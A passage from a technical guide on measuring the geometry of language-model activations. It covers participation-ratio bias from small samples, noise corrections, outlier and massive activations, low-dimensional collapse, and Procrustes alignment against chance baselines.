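With 30 points, true values of 100 and 1,000 produce participation ratios of 23 and 29. A ratio of 23 in a space of 4,096 dimensions is therefore low mostly because there are only 30 concepts, but a researcher might take it as evidence that the model represents its concepts in a small part of the space.

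The bias also distorts comparisons between domains. Suppose a researcher has vectors for 171 emotions and 30 tools, and the true value is 50 for both. The measured value would be about 38 for the emotions and about 19 for the tools, so the emotions would seem to vary in twice as many directions. Comparing the tools with random sets of 30 emotions would remove this difference.

The reason for the bias is easiest to see if all 30 centred points have length 1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then proportional to a sum over every ordered pair of points, in which each pair contributes the square of its dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The calculation has three steps:

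1. There are 30 × 30 = 900 ordered pairs, and 30 of them pair a point with itself. Each of these contributes 1.
2. In a space with 100 equally important directions, the squared dot product of two different points averages 1/100, so the other 870 pairs contribute 8.7.
3. The participation ratio is 900/(30 + 8.7) ≈ 23.

The 30 self-pairs contribute more than three times as much as all the other pairs together, although they carry no information about how the points are arranged. As points are added, the number of other pairs grows much faster than the number of self-pairs, so the bias shrinks.

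The neuron term arises in the same way, from pairing each neuron with itself. It matters to neuroscientists, who can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain. A researcher studying a language model can record all of the model's neurons. In the running example, removing the term would change the result only from 22.9 to 23.1.

The rule assumes that the number of points, the number of neurons and the true value are all large, and it ignores centring, which would lower the 23 to about 22. It also assumes that the points are at similar distances from their centre. If ten of the 30 concepts had much larger activations than the rest, they would account for nearly all of the variance, and the sample would behave as if it had ten points. The measured value would then be about 9 for a true value of 100.

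The other versions of effective dimension are biased too. Rottach and colleagues computed the entropy version on increasingly large samples of documents, and it began to level off only after about 10,000. Three of their 11 collections had fewer documents than that. Studies of concepts in language models typically have tens or hundreds of points.

### Correcting the bias

Chun and colleagues correct the participation ratio by leaving out the self-pairs. In the example with points of length 1, the average squared dot product over pairs of different points is 1/100, and its inverse is the true value of 100. The full method must also estimate the mean that it subtracts, so some of its terms involve four points at once. It averages only over combinations of different points, and likewise for neurons, so it needs at least four points.

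This works for the participation ratio because its formula uses only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, both of which can be written as averages over combinations of points. The corrected averages are unbiased. Their ratio is still slightly biased, as ratios of unbiased estimates generally are, but Chun and colleagues found that this remaining bias was usually negligible.

They first tested the method on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. Each input and each neuron was a random list of 50 numbers, and the neuron's activation was the dot product of the two lists plus a little noise. One test used 100 neurons and varied the number of inputs, and another used 200 inputs and varied the number of neurons. The corrected value stayed close to 50 over a wide range, with a very small bias when there were few inputs or neurons. By the rule above, the ordinary participation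 ratio for 200 inputs and 100 neurons would be about 29. The tests are strong evidence that the method corrects for sample size, but they are little evidence of how well it handles noise, because the noise had a variance of only 0.2, compared with 50 for the signal.

Chun and colleagues also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 neurons per layer. The inputs were the same 483 sentences in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish, Kazakh and Greek. They recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence, calculated the dimension for each language separately, and averaged over the nine. They repeated this with random subsets of the sentences, 50 of each size.

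The ordinary participation ratio fell sharply as the subsets shrank, while the corrected value stayed nearly the same. Correcting only for the number of neurons did not help, and correcting only for the number of sentences worked as well as correcting for both, as one would expect when the researcher can record every neuron. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the ordinary version was much too low in every layer but still showed the general rises and falls across layers, and the corrected version also showed finer changes.

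This test shows that the corrected value is stable but not whether it is accurate, because nobody knows the true dimension of Llama 3's activations. The correction was also the most stable option on brain recordings from mice, macaques and people.

The method assumes that the inputs are drawn independently, but the 600 activation vectors in the running example are not. About 3% of the pairs of different prompts share a concept. In the extreme case where all 20 prompts for a concept produce the same vector, each of these pairs would contribute 1 instead of 1/100. The corrected value would then be 24, hardly better than the uncorrected 23. To avoid this, the researcher can average each concept's vectors first, or leave out every combination that includes two prompts for the same concept.

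Corrected values from small samples are also sensitive to small errors in the measured value. For 30 points, solving the rule for the true value gives 84 if the measured value is 22, and 124 if it is 24. A 4% error in the measured value leads to an error of about 20% in the corrected value.

### Noise in averaged vectors

A concept vector averaged over a limited number of prompts contains some prompt-to-prompt scatter. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows that this scatter can make the participation ratio too high. If the scatter is about equal in all directions, it adds the same small amount to every eigenvalue. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these amounts can add up to a large share of the total variance while barely affecting the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

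Suppose the concepts truly vary in five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the scatter is equal in all 4,096 directions. After averaging 20 prompts per concept, the scatter accounts for half of the total variance. With an unlimited number of concepts, the participation ratio would be as follows:

| Prompts averaged per concept | Participation ratio (true value 5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,400 |
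| 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 6.0 |
| 1,200 | 5.2 |

Using only 30 concepts would lower the effective dimension measured with 20 prompts from 20 to about 12, still well above the true value of 5. The two biases partly cancel, but a researcher can't count on them to cancel exactly.

Real scatter is rarely equal in all directions, and scatter mostly in one direction can have the opposite effect. If the scatter in the example were all along one new direction, such as one that reflects sentence length, the eigenvalues would be 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio would fall to 3.3.

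Oskin corrects for the noise by splitting the contexts into two halves and averaging each half separately, which gives two versions of every vector. It then calculates the covariance between the two versions by multiplying deviations in one half by deviations in the other. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel out on average, while real differences between the vectors appear in both halves and remain.

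Oskin trained eight copies of a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 768 numbers per layer, and built one vector per token by averaging over contexts. Correcting for noise changed the participation ratio, which ranged from about 30 to 107, by less than 1 in every copy, so noise was not a serious problem there. The amount of scatter differed by a factor of 700 between the copies, and Oskin notes that better models tend to have more of it because their activations depend more on context. In other experiments, an uncorrected comparison could therefore make a better model look higher-dimensional than it is.

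Splitting the contexts does not correct for having too few tokens or concepts, since both halves contain the same ones. Chun and colleagues combine their correction with a similar split, using two recordings of the same neurons' responses to the same inputs. A language model normally produces the same activations each time it processes a given prompt, so the equivalent is two sets of prompts for each concept. The sets should use different templates, because the correction will not remove a template's effect on a particular concept if that effect appears in both sets.

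### All concepts, domain means and single domains

None of the formulas uses the domain labels, so shuffling the labels leaves the effective dimension of all the points unchanged. For example, regrouping the four points (0, 0), (0, 10), (1, 0) and (1, 10) in the previous section changed the sign of their silhouette, but their participation ratio is 1.02 under either grouping. A low or high effective dimension is therefore not evidence of whether a model groups concepts by domain.

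Labels matter once the researcher splits the total variance into variation between the domain means and variation of the concepts around their own domain's mean, as the Calinski-Harabasz index does. In the running example, the domain means can vary in at most four directions and the concepts can vary around those means in at most 25, five for each domain, for a maximum total of 29.

The effective dimensions do not add up in this way. Suppose the domain means vary equally in four directions, and the concepts vary around them in 25 other directions with a variance of 1 in each. The between-domain participation ratio is always 4 and the within-domain one is always 25, but the value for all the points depends on how far apart the domains are:

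| Variance in each between-domain direction | Share of variance between domains | Participation ratio of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 29 |
| 10 | 62% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 94% | 4.5 |

As the domains move apart, the value for all the points approaches 4, one less than the number of domains. A researcher who sorted 30 equally well-separated concepts into ten domains of three would get 9.4 in the last row instead of 4.5. A low overall value can therefore reflect how many domains the researcher chose. (Other reasons for a low value come in the next section.)

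Unlike the overall effective dimension, the share of variance between domains measures grouping. For five domains of six concepts each, shuffling the labels gives an average share of 4/29, or about 14%. A share of 62% would be far above that, but differences in the prompts could cause it, just as they can raise a silhouette score.

The between-domain dimension needs the same comparison with shuffled labels, because the means of random groups also tend to spread out evenly when the concepts vary in many directions. If the true dimension of the concepts is 100, five random groups of six would give a between-domain participation ratio of about 3.8, so a value close to the maximum of 4 would not distinguish real domains from random groups. A value of 1.5 would be more interesting if shuffled labels rarely gave one so low. It would mean that the domain means lie mostly along one line, perhaps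 from concrete domains such as tools to abstract ones such as legal terms.

Six concepts are too few to estimate the effective dimension of a single domain well. True dimensions of 20 and 100 would give measured values of about 3.9 and 4.7. Using 20 prompts per concept gives 120 activation vectors for animals, but most of the extra variation is between prompts for the same animal. To find out whether animals vary in more directions than tools, the researcher needs more animals and more tools, in equal numbers.

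## Low-dimensional collapse and its causes

Low-dimensional collapse means that a few directions hold nearly all the variance in a set of activation vectors. Sometimes this happens because the model has compressed its information about the concepts. It can also happen because one coordinate has a much larger scale than the others, or because of the choice of tokens or prompts. Some networks collapse before any training.

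### Oversized coordinates

Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1, and one more has a variance of 10,000. The eigenvalues add up to 14,095 and their squares to about 100 million, so the participation ratio is about 2. Removing the large coordinate raises it to 4,095. The 90% count is 2,687 even with that coordinate included. A participation ratio far below the 90% count is therefore a reason to look for one or two directions with very large variance.

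A researcher can check for this by leaving out the coordinates with the largest variance or by rescaling all coordinates to equal variance. Rescaling only helps when the large variance lies along individual coordinates. If the variance of 10,000 lay along a diagonal direction involving all 4,096 coordinates equally, every coordinate would already have the same variance, and rescaling would leave the ratio at 2.

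Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four language models with 768 coordinates per layer and found that one to five of these, which they called "rogue dimensions", dominated the cosine similarity between tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without that coordinate, the cosine similarities in the layer explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. After standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

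Large coordinates can still matter to a model's output. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight newer models and found 4 to 38 coordinates with extreme values on most inputs. Setting the 36 such coordinates in Pythia 12B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. In most of the models, the extreme coordinates helped to predict frequent words such as "the". This function has little to do with how a model arranges animals and tools, but it is a reason to report the dimension both with and without these coordinates instead of treating them as errors.

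### Massive activations on the first token

A second kind of outlier appears on only a few tokens, usually including the first one in the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gave these values their name and found that they hardly depend on the input. Researchers now know much more about where they come from:

- **They start and end at particular layers.** Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the seventh of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers adds them and the last two cancel them.
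- **A single input coordinate can trigger them.** Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, confirmed this in six models from four families. In Llama 3.2 1B, a value of about 8.8 in that coordinate leads to values of about 400.
- **Their location varies between training runs.** McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates of each copy had no overlap with those of the others, so a list of outliers from one model is no use for another.

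Massive activations are not inevitable either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them without harming the model's ability to predict text.

The effect of very long token vectors on effective dimension depends on which tokens the researcher includes. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) treated all the tokens of one prompt as a set of points, without subtracting their mean, and calculated the entropy that underlies one version of effective dimension. The entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley. They proved that one very long vector is enough to cause this, because the largest squared singular value is at least that vector's squared length. For example, suppose the first token has a vector of length 100, another 500 tokens have vectors of length 1, and all the vectors are at right angles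 to each other. The first token's direction then holds 95% of the total squared length, and the participation ratio is 1.1 with the first token and 500 without it.

They also tested the explanation on Llama 3 8B by removing the part of the first layer's output that makes the first token's vector so long. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the massive activation causes the valley in that model. It also weakens the interpretation Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues favour, that the middle layers compress the prompt's content, because an entropy that depends almost entirely on one token is little evidence about the others. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a similar valley in an ordinary model and none in a design with narrower middle layers. Repeating both measurements without the first token would show whether the two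 models also differ in the remaining tokens.

Using only the last token of each prompt avoids the problem, but averaging over all tokens can bring it back in another form. Suppose the first token has a value of 400 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near 0. The average is about 40 for a prompt of ten tokens and 20 for a prompt of twenty, so the direction of largest variation would reflect prompt length. Excluding the first token prevents this. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, averaged from the 50th token onward.

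### Uncentred means and prompt endings

PCA subtracts the mean of the points, but some programs calculate effective dimension from the singular values of the raw activations. A large shared mean then counts as a direction of variation. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, which would give a participation ratio of about 1.03 on raw activations even if that coordinate never varied. An easy way to check for this is to subtract the mean and recalculate.

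Prompts with identical endings can also produce a large shared mean. If every prompt ends in the word "is" and the researcher records activations at the last token, they start out almost the same for every concept. Information about the concept reaches that token only through attention, which passes information between tokens. In the early layers, the differences that remain after centring may be tiny and mostly reflect the token's position in the prompt. Effective dimension does not depend on scale, so it cannot show how small these differences are. The researcher should also report the total variance and compare the result with that from activations recorded at the concept's own token.

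Mixing prompts with different endings can cause a worse collapse. Suppose activations vary in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. If half the prompts end in a full stop and half in a question mark, and this separates the two halves by 50 in a new direction, that direction has a variance of 625 and the participation ratio falls from 100 to about 1.3. Subtracting the mean for each kind of ending restores the ratio to 100.

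Using too few concepts also lowers the measured dimension, for the reasons in the previous section. A quick way to test for this is to repeat the calculation on random halves of the concepts. If the true value is 100, the participation ratio would fall from about 23 with 30 concepts to about 13 with 15, whereas it would hardly change if a single direction dominates.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers are the clearest case of real compression. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained networks of three architectures on seven datasets, and continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They recorded the activations just before the final classification step. The variation among images of the same class shrank towards zero. After centring, the class means approached equal lengths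 and equal angles, and the cosine between any two of the C class means approached −1/(C − 1). Points arranged this way form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

When neural collapse is complete, the silhouette score for the class labels is 1 and the participation ratio is C − 1, where C is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the ratio would be 999. Neural collapse therefore produces a low dimension only when there are few classes.

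The average cosine between class means is poor evidence for neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) shows that centring alone determines this average when the vectors have equal length, and he withdraws some of his earlier claims for this reason. An average of −0.25 among five domain means is therefore not evidence for or against collapse. The informative quantities are how much the individual cosines differ and how much variation remains within each domain.

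In language models, most of the variation remains. Abrahao grouped activations in the next-to-last layer of 14 models by the next token in the text, and sorted those tokens into ten categories with k-means. In 13 of the models, differences between categories accounted for 4% to 12% of the variance, and differences between tokens in the same category for 4% to 13%. The other 79% to 91% came from the same next token occurring in different contexts. Abrahao argues that variation within a category is necessary because choosing among its tokens depends on the context, and proves a lower bound on this variation for categories of two tokens.

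### Dimension across layers

A model may also compress its activations because it is about to choose between a few possible outputs. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at each layer of 28 open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The dimension rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then fell. In most models, the peak was close to the first layer where a confident answer could be read from the activations.

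The rise and fall were clearest in what each layer adds to the running total of activations, and more gradual in the total itself. Larger models tended to peak earlier and end lower. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the changes steeper.

The decline is consistent with a narrowing towards one of a few answers, but the evidence is limited. Joshi and colleagues used nearest-neighbour estimators, including TwoNN, and Schulte and Rügamer dispute that such estimators track the true intrinsic dimension. The questions also follow templates, so shared prompt endings could partly explain the low values in the early layers. To test whether a narrow range of possible answers causes a collapse in the late layers, a researcher could ask "Is a hammer a tool?" in one set of prompts and "What is a hammer for?" in another. If the dimension collapses in those layers only for the first set, the form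 of the question is the likely cause.

The mid-layer peak is compatible with the compression valley at similar depths because the two findings come from different sets of tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared all the tokens within a prompt, while Joshi and colleagues compared the last tokens of many prompts. A layer can have one very long first-token vector while its last-token vectors still vary in many directions from question to question. A claim that a model's middle layers are low-dimensional is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tokens were compared.

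### Dimension over training

Effective dimension does not move steadily in one direction as a model learns. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured it in OLMo-2 and Pythia models at intermediate stages of training. They passed 15,000 text sequences through each version and recorded the last token's activations in the final layer.

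They used two measures, RankMe and αReQ. RankMe is the entropy version of effective dimension, calculated from the eigenvalues. αReQ measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink by fitting a curve in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α means a lower dimension. If 4,096 eigenvalues followed the curve exactly, the participation ratio would be about 48 for α = 1 and 2.5 for α = 2.

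| Phase | Effective dimension | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapsed rapidly | The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising |
| Expansion | Grew two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly matched short word sequences in the training data |
| Compression | Fell again | Accuracy on factual questions in the TriviaQA test rose sharply |

The phases appeared in both model families and in intermediate layers, although the largest OLMo-2 model that Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. Low dimension thus occurs both near the start of training, when the model can do very little, and later, as it improves at factual questions. The researchers acknowledge that the link to abilities is a correlation.

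A model may depend on many small directions even when a few large ones hold most of the variance. When the researchers kept only the ten largest directions, Pythia 1B's accuracy on SciQ, a science test, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, and OLMo-2 7B's fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing the largest directions instead had little effect.

Training after the main phase changes the dimension again. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of this training. RankMe rose during the first two, in which the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers, and fell during the third, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems on a mathematics test than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256, which suggests that its answers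 had become less varied. A difference in dimension between a base model and its chat version may therefore come from the type of training rather than the concepts in the study.

Abrahao tracked the share of variance that lies between categories over training, which is closer to what a silhouette measures. In Pythia models, this share started at about 3% and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, long before the models performed best. It later fell to about 6%, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. OLMo-2 1B followed a similar path.

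Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in cosine distances. Activations for different texts were farther apart when a model predicted those texts well. They also tracked 500 groups of 100 similar passages while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained, and distances grew both between and within the groups. This is compatible with the compression phase, because points can move apart while most of the variance shifts to fewer directions.

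### Untrained networks

A collapse can come from the architecture alone. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* compares trained language models with versions with random weights. It builds on a theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues about a simplified network in which attention repeatedly pulls tokens towards one another. With infinitely many layers, the tokens all end up at the same point.

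The experiments used GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The prompts included a Wikipedia passage, part of the *Iliad* and some Python code. One measure was the share of token pairs in a prompt whose cosine similarity was above 0.9.

| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1.0 by about the third layer |
| ALBERT-base, trained, at its usual 12 layers | about 0 |
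| GPT-2 Large, untrained | about 0.75 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL, trained | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained | 0.87 to 0.97 |

The effective rank of untrained ALBERT fell to between 1.1 and 1.6 almost immediately. Trained ALBERT-base also reached about 1.4, but only when run for many more layers than usual. These figures use unsquared singular values, so an effective rank based on eigenvalues would be even lower.

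Neither measure subtracts the mean over tokens, so a large shared vector could account for some of the similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates with large means in GPT-2. A shared vector would affect how we interpret the collapse more than it would affect the main result, which is that random weights can produce collapse and training can reduce it. Trained GPT-2 Small looks more collapsed than untrained GPT-2 Large, so the value alone is not enough to tell whether a network has learned anything.

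The share of variance between categories, by contrast, rose in OLMo-2 1B from 0.2% before training to about 11% after 4 trillion tokens. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for both effective dimension and silhouette score. If it has the same low dimension on the same prompts, the architecture or the prompts are enough to explain the collapse. If it also has the same silhouette score, the domains probably differ in something superficial, such as length or shared tokens.

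### Combining silhouette and dimension

Either silhouette can occur with either dimension:

| | Low effective dimension | High effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **High silhouette** | Two tight clumps, far apart. Silhouette near 1, participation ratio near 1 | A hundred tight clumps, all equally far apart. Silhouette near 1, participation ratio near 99 |
| **Low silhouette** | Points along one axis, such as prompt length, with every domain spread over all of it. Silhouette near 0, participation ratio near 1 | Two round domains in 4,096 dimensions, with centres 10 standard deviations apart. Silhouette 0.006, participation ratio about 3,600 |

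A high silhouette and a high effective dimension can occur together only when there are many domains. With five equally spaced, round domains, a silhouette of 0.5 means that about 71% of the variance lies in the four directions between the domain means. The participation ratio then can't exceed about 8, however evenly the rest of the variance is distributed. With 100 domains, the limit is about 177. When a study with few domains finds a high silhouette, a low dimension is therefore expected and is not a separate finding.

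Domains in the bottom right may be fully separable, as in the table, or may not differ at all. A linear probe tested on new concepts can help distinguish these cases. Single activations in language models probably belong near this corner. If Abrahao's ten categories were round and equally spaced, a between-category share of 8% would correspond to a silhouette of only about 0.05.

The bottom left is the easiest to misread, because a plot of the first two components may look highly organized. For example, the four points from the section on negative silhouettes fall there when grouped as animals and tools, but move to the top left when grouped as statements and questions.

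To test whether a collapse is related to domains, the researcher can calculate how much of the variance along the first component lies between domains. If the share is no higher than with shuffled labels, the researcher can correlate the concepts' positions along the component with prompt length, token position, word frequency and template. The researcher can then remove the component and recalculate the silhouette to see whether it was obscuring a grouping by domain in the other directions.

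## Procrustes alignment between models and between domains

Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points, such as the activations of two models for the same 30 concepts, whereas silhouette scores and effective dimension each describe a single set. It rotates or reflects one set to match the other as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch measures how much their shapes differ.

### The calculation

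Suppose two models each produce two numbers for four concepts:

| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (8, 14) |
| horse | (2, −1) | (12, 14) |
| hammer | (−2, 1) | (8, 6) |
| saw | (−2, −1) | (12, 6) |

1. **Match the points.** Each row pairs a concept's point in model A with its point in model B.
2. **Centre each set.** Model A's points already average zero. Subtracting (10, 10) from model B's gives (−2, 4), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (2, −4).
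3. **Scale each set.** Divide all coordinates by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √20 for A and √80 for B. Call the results X and Y.
4. **Calculate the cross-product XᵀY.** For every pairing of a coordinate in A with a coordinate in B, multiply the two values for each concept and add up the products. The result is a matrix with rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0).
5. **Take the singular value decomposition.** This writes the matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ contains the singular values, here 0.8 and 0.2.
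6. **Rotate.** The best rotation or reflection is Q = UVᵀ. Here it is a quarter turn, which puts model A's points exactly on model B's.
7. **Read off the similarity.** The similarity S is the sum of the singular values. It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 1.

Papers report different functions of S, and some omit the scaling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a score that equals the last column below when the two sets have the same size.

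| Similarity S | Squared mismatch with the best rescaling, 1 − S² | Distance, √(2 − 2S) | 1 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

A reader who sees "0.37" therefore needs to know the formula to tell whether the match is good or bad.

### What does not affect the score

Procrustes alignment removes differences in location by centring, in size by scaling, and in orientation by rotation. The score also doesn't depend on which coordinates hold the information. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) split a model's coordinates at random into two halves and correlated the distances between inputs in one half with those in the other. Rotating the activations lowered this correlation from 0.903 to nearly zero but left every distance between full vectors unchanged, so the Procrustes similarity between the original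 and rotated versions is 1. A perfect Procrustes match is therefore not evidence that individual neurons in two models do the same thing.

Directions with little variance have little influence on S. If two models agree perfectly except in a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance, S is at least 0.99. If prompt length accounts for 95% of the variance in both models, S will be about 0.95 or higher however the models arrange the concepts.

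Many pairs of models have different widths, such as 4,096 and 3,584. The simplest solution is to add 512 zeros to each of the shorter vectors, which does not change the distances between them. Another is to reduce the wider set with PCA. This loses nothing for 30 concepts, because the centred points vary in at most 29 directions, but it discards some variance when there are more points than remaining dimensions.

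Some researchers also whiten the activations, which means rescaling every principal component to the same variance. With 30 concepts, whitening all 29 components makes the points in each model equidistant. Any two models then match perfectly, even if one produces random numbers. Whitening is only safe with many more points than components, or when the researcher scores points left out of the fit.

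When S is 1, every distance in one set is the same multiple of the matching distance in the other, so the two sets have the same Euclidean silhouette for any labels and the same participation ratio. In the example, both models have a silhouette of 0.53 for animals and tools and a participation ratio of 1.47.

The similarity does not show that either model groups concepts by domain, because the calculation never uses the domain labels. If the researcher had put dog and hammer in one domain and horse and saw in the other, the silhouette would be −0.19 in both models, and S would still be 1.

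Equal silhouette scores do not imply a match either. If dog and horse swap positions in model B, the model's participation ratio and its silhouette score for animals and tools stay the same, but S falls to 0.8.

### Chance alignment

Procrustes similarity can be close to 1 for unrelated sets of points. For example, 30 random points from a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so they nearly form a regular simplex, the shape that class means approach in neural collapse. Another 30 random points form almost the same shape. Because all corners of a regular simplex are equivalent, a rotation can nearly align the two sets however the researcher pairs their points.

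For round clouds of n points in d dimensions, the expected similarity is about 1 − n/(4d) when n is at most d, and about 0.85 × √(d/n) when n is much larger than d.

| Number of points | Expected similarity of unrelated sets in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.998 |
| 600 | 0.96 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 |
| 40,960 | 0.27 |

With 30 points, the best rotation leaves only about 0.35% of the squared distance unexplained. A reported similarity of 0.99 for 30 concepts may therefore be worse than chance.

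Real activations rarely vary equally in all directions, and chance similarity is lower when most of the variance lies in a few directions. If 30 concepts varied equally in only ten directions, chance similarity would be about 0.5. The permutation baseline gives the right value if the researcher refits the rotation after each shuffle of the pairing.

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball", then compared its vectors for the instructions with those of several language models. After alignment, the typical mismatch with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek was 0.75 to 0.80, against a baseline of 1.0 for unrelated vectors. If the mismatch is 1 − S², as that baseline suggests, S is about 0.45 to 0.5.

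But Milano and Nolfi fitted and scored the rotation on the same 108 instructions, and the agent's vectors have 128 numbers. Two unrelated sets of 108 vectors that vary equally in all 128 directions would have a similarity of about 0.79, which is a mismatch of 0.38. The agent's vectors probably vary in far fewer directions, which would bring the mismatch expected by chance closer to 1, but measuring it would require shuffling the pairings. They did run such a test on a different measure, which gives better evidence of a match. The share of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours that two models have in common was about 0.70 for these language models, compared with 0.14 expected by chance.

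A related problem can occur when researchers train a model to match a target. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to arrange sentences the way people's brain responses do. Rahbar measured the match with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between all pairs of points in one set with those in the other. Training raised CKA from 0.10 to 0.34. Training on brain responses assigned to the wrong sentences raised it to as much as 0.31, so most of the increase did not depend on the correct pairing.

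### Width, depth and calibration

Gröger and colleagues studied how chance alignment affects the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. The evidence included similarity scores that rose with capability, but Gröger and colleagues found two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike.

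The width confounder is the chance alignment described above. For independent data with a variance of 1 in every coordinate, they show that the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix add up to dₓd_y/(n − 1) on average, where dₓ and d_y are the two widths and n is the number of inputs. This sum grows with width, so measures based on all pairs of points, including CKA and Procrustes, start from a higher baseline in wider models. By contrast, the expected share of common neighbours among k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) for any width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

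Width also inflates scores when two models do share something. Gröger and colleagues give an example where the true CKA is below 1, and prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. When they compared image models from the same family on 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

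Depth is a confounder because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the models were unrelated, testing each pair at the 5% level would still give about 51 significant results by chance. In simulations with random numbers, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

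Their correction has four steps:

1. Calculate the reported score, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the pairing of inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real score among them.
4. Convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

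After correction, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.5, as does a raw score of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.8. The search for the highest-scoring pair of layers has to be repeated in every shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair separately and then took the maximum, deeper models still got higher scores.

They then repeated the original test on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability, before and after correction. Procrustes alignment is slow to recompute hundreds of times, so they tested it on only 48 of the pairs, which combined 12 language models with four DINOv2 image models.

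| Measure | Pairs | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for sample size | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

This is strong evidence that width and depth produced much of the apparent convergence in the measures that use all distances. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the global measure tested and the neighbour measure, so the correction weakened the trend with capability but not the evidence that the models' overall shapes are related. The Procrustes figure is less certain than the others because it involves only 12 language models and one family of image models.

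Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They found no such agreement on how far apart close neighbours are.

### Later work on neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measures are local and depend only on which points are close, while CKA and Procrustes are global and depend on numerical distances. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that doesn't depend on numerical distances. It connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links the two networks share.

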